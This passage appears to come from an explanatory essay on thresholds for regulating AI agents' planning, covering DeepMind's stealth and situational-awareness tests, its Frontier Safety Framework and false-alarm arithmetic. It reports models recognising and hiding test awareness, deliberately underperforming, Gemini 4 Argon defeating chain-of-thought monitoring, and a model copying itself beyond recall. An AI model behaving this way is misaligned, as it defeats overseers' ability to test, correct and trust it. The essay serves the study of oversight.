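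The evidence also quickly becomes harder to collect as action sequences get longer. With only ten permitted actions, there are 10,000 sequences of four actions and 100,000 of five. A regulator could check a sample, but a capable planner might choose a rare sequence that the sample missed.

The count doesn't measure planning either. When the corridor in our maze was blocked, the searcher needed nine moves and the wall-follower thirteen. A limit of ten moves would stop the wall-follower, which never predicts anything, but not the searcher, which plans. A database agent could also come under the limit as it improves, because a better plan often takes fewer steps. So the limit is better seen as a restriction on unsupervised operation, which may be worth having whatever the agent's reasons for acting. Osogami calls it a baseline for further research and intends it to slow the development of autonomous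 agents.

#### An agency score

Boddy and Joseph would regulate agency directly, using the probes behind their proposed sliders to score preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. They argue that existing benchmarks don't separate intelligence from agency because the benchmarks mostly measure whether agents complete tasks. A regulator could require tests at standard agency levels, set lower limits for sensitive industries and prohibit any system above an absolute ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher scores, which would give companies a reason to use less agency where they don't need it.

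If the score worked, a model could become much better at database work without getting closer to the ceiling. But Boddy and Joseph haven't tested the probes or said what score would be dangerous. Combining the three dimensions into one score would also be difficult. An agent that asks before each action but never gives up could have the same average as one that never asks but gives up easily, though the second might be more dangerous in a power station.

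#### Stealth and situational awareness

The last option is to measure whether a model could get around the people overseeing it. In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, Phuong and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed tests for two abilities that they believe are required for *scheming*, in which a model knowingly and deceptively pursues an objective that its developer doesn't share. *Situational awareness* is the ability to work out facts about the deployment setting and use them, and *stealth* is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it.

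The tests support a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Phuong and colleagues argue that a model would need at least basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth, which they set at the 95th percentile of people, to cause severe harm by scheming. A model that falls short very likely can't scheme successfully, whatever its goals. They gave five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests to seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They credited the models with passing two of the stealth tests and three of the awareness tests, which by their argument is too few for the models to be able to cause severe harm by scheming.

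Those models are now old. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google reported in October 2026 that it couldn't rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the company's threshold for these abilities. That doesn't mean Argon has reached the threshold, but Google can no longer rely on a clear lack of ability, as Phuong and colleagues did for Gemini 2.5.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

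The threshold comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The company has changed its approach several times. Version 3.0 (September 2025) described its misalignment levels as exploratory and illustrative only, and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 (April 2026) replaced those levels with a "Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level".

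A model reaches this level when its "instrumental reasoning abilities" give it enough situational awareness and stealth that, without additional safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The definitions of both abilities are close to those of Phuong and colleagues, except that stealth here means getting around only basic oversight.

The framework sets a threshold for instrumental reasoning, which is closely related to consequentialist planning, but not for planning itself. A model could plan months ahead and stay below that threshold if it were bad at avoiding oversight. The threshold therefore measures something narrower than planning and closer to the danger that concerns Cohen and colleagues, an agent that can defeat the checks on it.

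Reaching the level has much milder consequences than a ban. Google DeepMind will periodically assess the model's remaining risk, and will add safeguards such as monitoring of its chain of thought if it judges the risk from internal use unacceptable. It must find the risk acceptable before outside release or high-risk internal use, but not before it develops the model further. Cohen and colleagues think the threshold should stop further development.

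The company's two higher *Critical Capability Levels* in the same part of the framework concern AI research. A model reaches one when people have used it to accelerate AI progress substantially, and the other when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Planning might help a model reach either level, but so would many other skills.

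*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the addition of an earlier level but calls the stealth definition "notably vague". The framework doesn't specify which tests would show that a model had reached this level, which the reviewer considers arguably the most important of the new levels to get right. The objection matters because two evaluators could give Argon the same tests, agree on every score and still disagree about whether they "cannot rule out" a loss of control.

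### Why frameworks start with capability

Capability is a convenient first check because a developer who shows that a model can't do something harmful doesn't need to know whether the model has the goal of doing it. Google DeepMind accepts the risk of a model that reaches none of the company's capability levels because such a model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the harm.

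Capability also depends less on circumstances. A model may refuse to steal a password in one conversation and agree in another, but if it lacks a hacking skill, it can't use that skill in either. Testers can look for the skill by giving the model better tools, more time to reason and clear instructions to try, but they can't learn this way how often the model would use the skill unasked.

Developers usually consider propensity after capability. Once a model reaches the stealth level, Google DeepMind may still find the risk acceptable if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed for a serious misalignment risk. This order is sensible, but it makes evidence about propensity important just when that evidence is least reliable, because the model may by then be able to recognise tests and evade oversight.

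Other companies also separate propensities from capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports "concerning propensities" and "dual-use capabilities" under different headings. Anthropic's *Pilot Risk Report* (2025) uses both in one argument, claiming that the company's models had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks and lacked consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic also considers whether deception could have distorted the evidence for each claim, and says it lacks high confidence that its tests brought out the models' full abilities. Two such claims are better than one if they could fail for different reasons, but the second adds little if a model's ability to deceive testers could undermine both.

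#### When a model knows that it is being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it can distort a measure of propensity. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the situations it thinks are real and never in those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see it break the rule in 1% of all tests. If a later version recognises 99%, they will see violations in only 0.1%. The measured rate falls by 90%, although the model behaves just as badly in real use.

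Testers who knew how many tests the model had recognised could correct for this, since $0.01/0.1$ gives the true rate of 10%. In practice, they often have to estimate this number by counting how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on an Anthropic model, notes that such mentions might peak and then decline as models become aware enough to stop talking about tests. A fall in the count could therefore mean that the model recognises fewer tests or that it hides its awareness better.

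thezvi reports that evaluation awareness is much higher in Gemini 4 Argon and that there is evidence in both directions about how much it affects the results. In one remark he quotes, Argon decides against hijacking a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Argon did the right thing, but its reason might not apply where it expected no researcher to be watching. He also writes that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when it has a motive to, though at some cost to its performance on hard tasks.

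A model that understood the consequences of a high score on a capability test could deliberately do badly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance even in connection with chemical and biological weapons tests. Stealth tests are especially vulnerable, because a model that is good enough at evading oversight may be able to hide that ability from the test. Testers have to catch the ability while it is still too weak to defeat the test, so the threshold needs to be low and the tests frequent.

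### False alarms and misses

How low the threshold should be depends partly on how often the test is wrong. In an invented example, a regulator tests 1,000 model versions, of which 20 have a dangerous form of planning. The test is right for 90% of the versions that have it and 90% of those that don't.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the property | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Doesn't have it | 98 | 882 | 980 |
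| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms (16%) are correct, because harmless versions far outnumber dangerous ones. The regulator also clears two dangerous versions. With a test this good, an alarm is a reason to look more closely but poor grounds for a permanent ban.

Whether it is worth acting on an alarm depends on what each mistake costs. Let $C_F$ be the cost of restricting a harmless version and $C_M$ the cost of leaving a dangerous one unrestricted. If restriction prevents the harm, acting on all the alarms is worthwhile when

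$$18\,C_M>98\,C_F,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{C_M}{C_F}>5.4$$

If an alarm leads to two weeks of extra monitoring, a miss could easily be more than five times as bad as a false alarm. If the developer must instead destroy a model that took months to train, the two are closer, at least when the miss causes limited damage.

The regulator could also lower the cutoff. Suppose the test then catches 19 of the 20 dangerous versions but wrongly flags 30% of the rest, which is 294. The lower cutoff catches one more dangerous version but adds 196 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss is more than 196 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would say it is when a miss means a permanent loss of control over AI systems, but it probably isn't for an agent that sometimes bypasses a manager's approval.

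The calculation suggests using more than one threshold. A low threshold could trigger modest measures, such as closer monitoring and further tests, and a higher one could trigger a pause or ban. Google DeepMind's two kinds of level partly follow this pattern, although neither triggers a ban on development.

The numbers of correct and false alarms also depend on how common planning is. If 200 of the 1,000 versions had it, the same test would give 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones. As planning becomes more common, an alarm from the same test is more likely to be correct. But a regulator rarely knows how common planning is, because finding out requires a test of this kind.

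### Growth between tests

Even a perfect test can give its warning too late if the measured quantity grows quickly. In a second invented example, some dangerous ability doubles every four months, and the developer tests for it every three. Between tests it can grow by a factor of

$$2^{3/4}\approx1.68$$

A model that scores just below the alarm level in one test can therefore score 1.68 times as high by the next. To make sure it hasn't passed the dangerous level by then, the developer has to set the alarm at $1/1.68$, or about 60%, of the dangerous level.

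This leaves no time to respond. If safeguards take another month to prepare, the ability can double before they are ready, so the alarm must be set at 50% of the dangerous level. If the developer tests only once a year, the ability can grow eightfold between tests, so the alarm must be at 12.5% even with an instant response. If three-monthly tests may understate the ability by a fifth, the alarm should be lowered from 60% to about 48%. And if progress speeds up so that the ability doubles every two months, a model that just missed the 60% alarm could be 68% above the dangerous level by the next test.

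Google DeepMind applies the same principle to its Critical Capability Levels, using *alert thresholds* meant to flag a model that may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. The company says it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress makes the safety margin too small. The framework doesn't include the size of that margin.

The arithmetic works only for a quantity that grows smoothly on a meaningful scale. METR's task time horizon has such a scale, but it measures competence. The stealth and situational awareness tests measure something closer to the danger, but a score of 60% on the eleven tests means little, because the remaining tests may be much harder, or one new skill may be enough to pass them all. If dangerous behaviour appears suddenly once a model understands its own situation, as Arbital's page predicts, extrapolating from earlier scores would give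 little warning.

### The case for a low threshold, and the case against

The best argument for a low threshold is that evidence may get worse as models improve. A developer who waits for clearer signs of dangerous planning may end up with a model that can hide them. Mistakes caused by a low threshold are also easier to correct. If a regulator restricts a harmless model, the developer can appeal and release it later, but there may be no way to recall a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

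A company that sets its own threshold also has a reason to set it too high, even if everyone there is honest. False alarms mostly hurt the company, through lost sales and delays, while much of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. Outside review could help, though the GovAI reviewer notes that Google DeepMind promises to involve outside experts only "as needed".

The first objection to a low threshold is the 98 false alarms. Staff who see that most alarms are false may stop taking even the correct ones seriously. A threshold low enough to catch every agent that prepares for later steps would also catch the agent that reserves disk space before it copies the records, and companies would lose much of what makes agents useful. It would also hinder researchers, who need fairly capable planners to develop methods for detecting and controlling planning.

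A strict threshold can also fail if only some developers apply it. Google DeepMind warns that certain safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Its rules therefore say it may judge the security of a model at the stealth level adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. This avoids burdensome safeguards that would do little good alone, but a careless industry could lower the standard for everyone. Cohen proposes treaties with verification, which would take time to negotiate while AI abilities continued to grow.

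These objections are strongest against low thresholds that trigger severe consequences. They are weaker against a low threshold that requires more frequent tests, independent review and monitoring, because the database agent could keep operating under those measures. Justifying a ban requires better evidence or a much worse possible outcome. Cohen and colleagues believe that the possible outcome is already bad enough for sufficiently capable agents, so they would not wait for better evidence.
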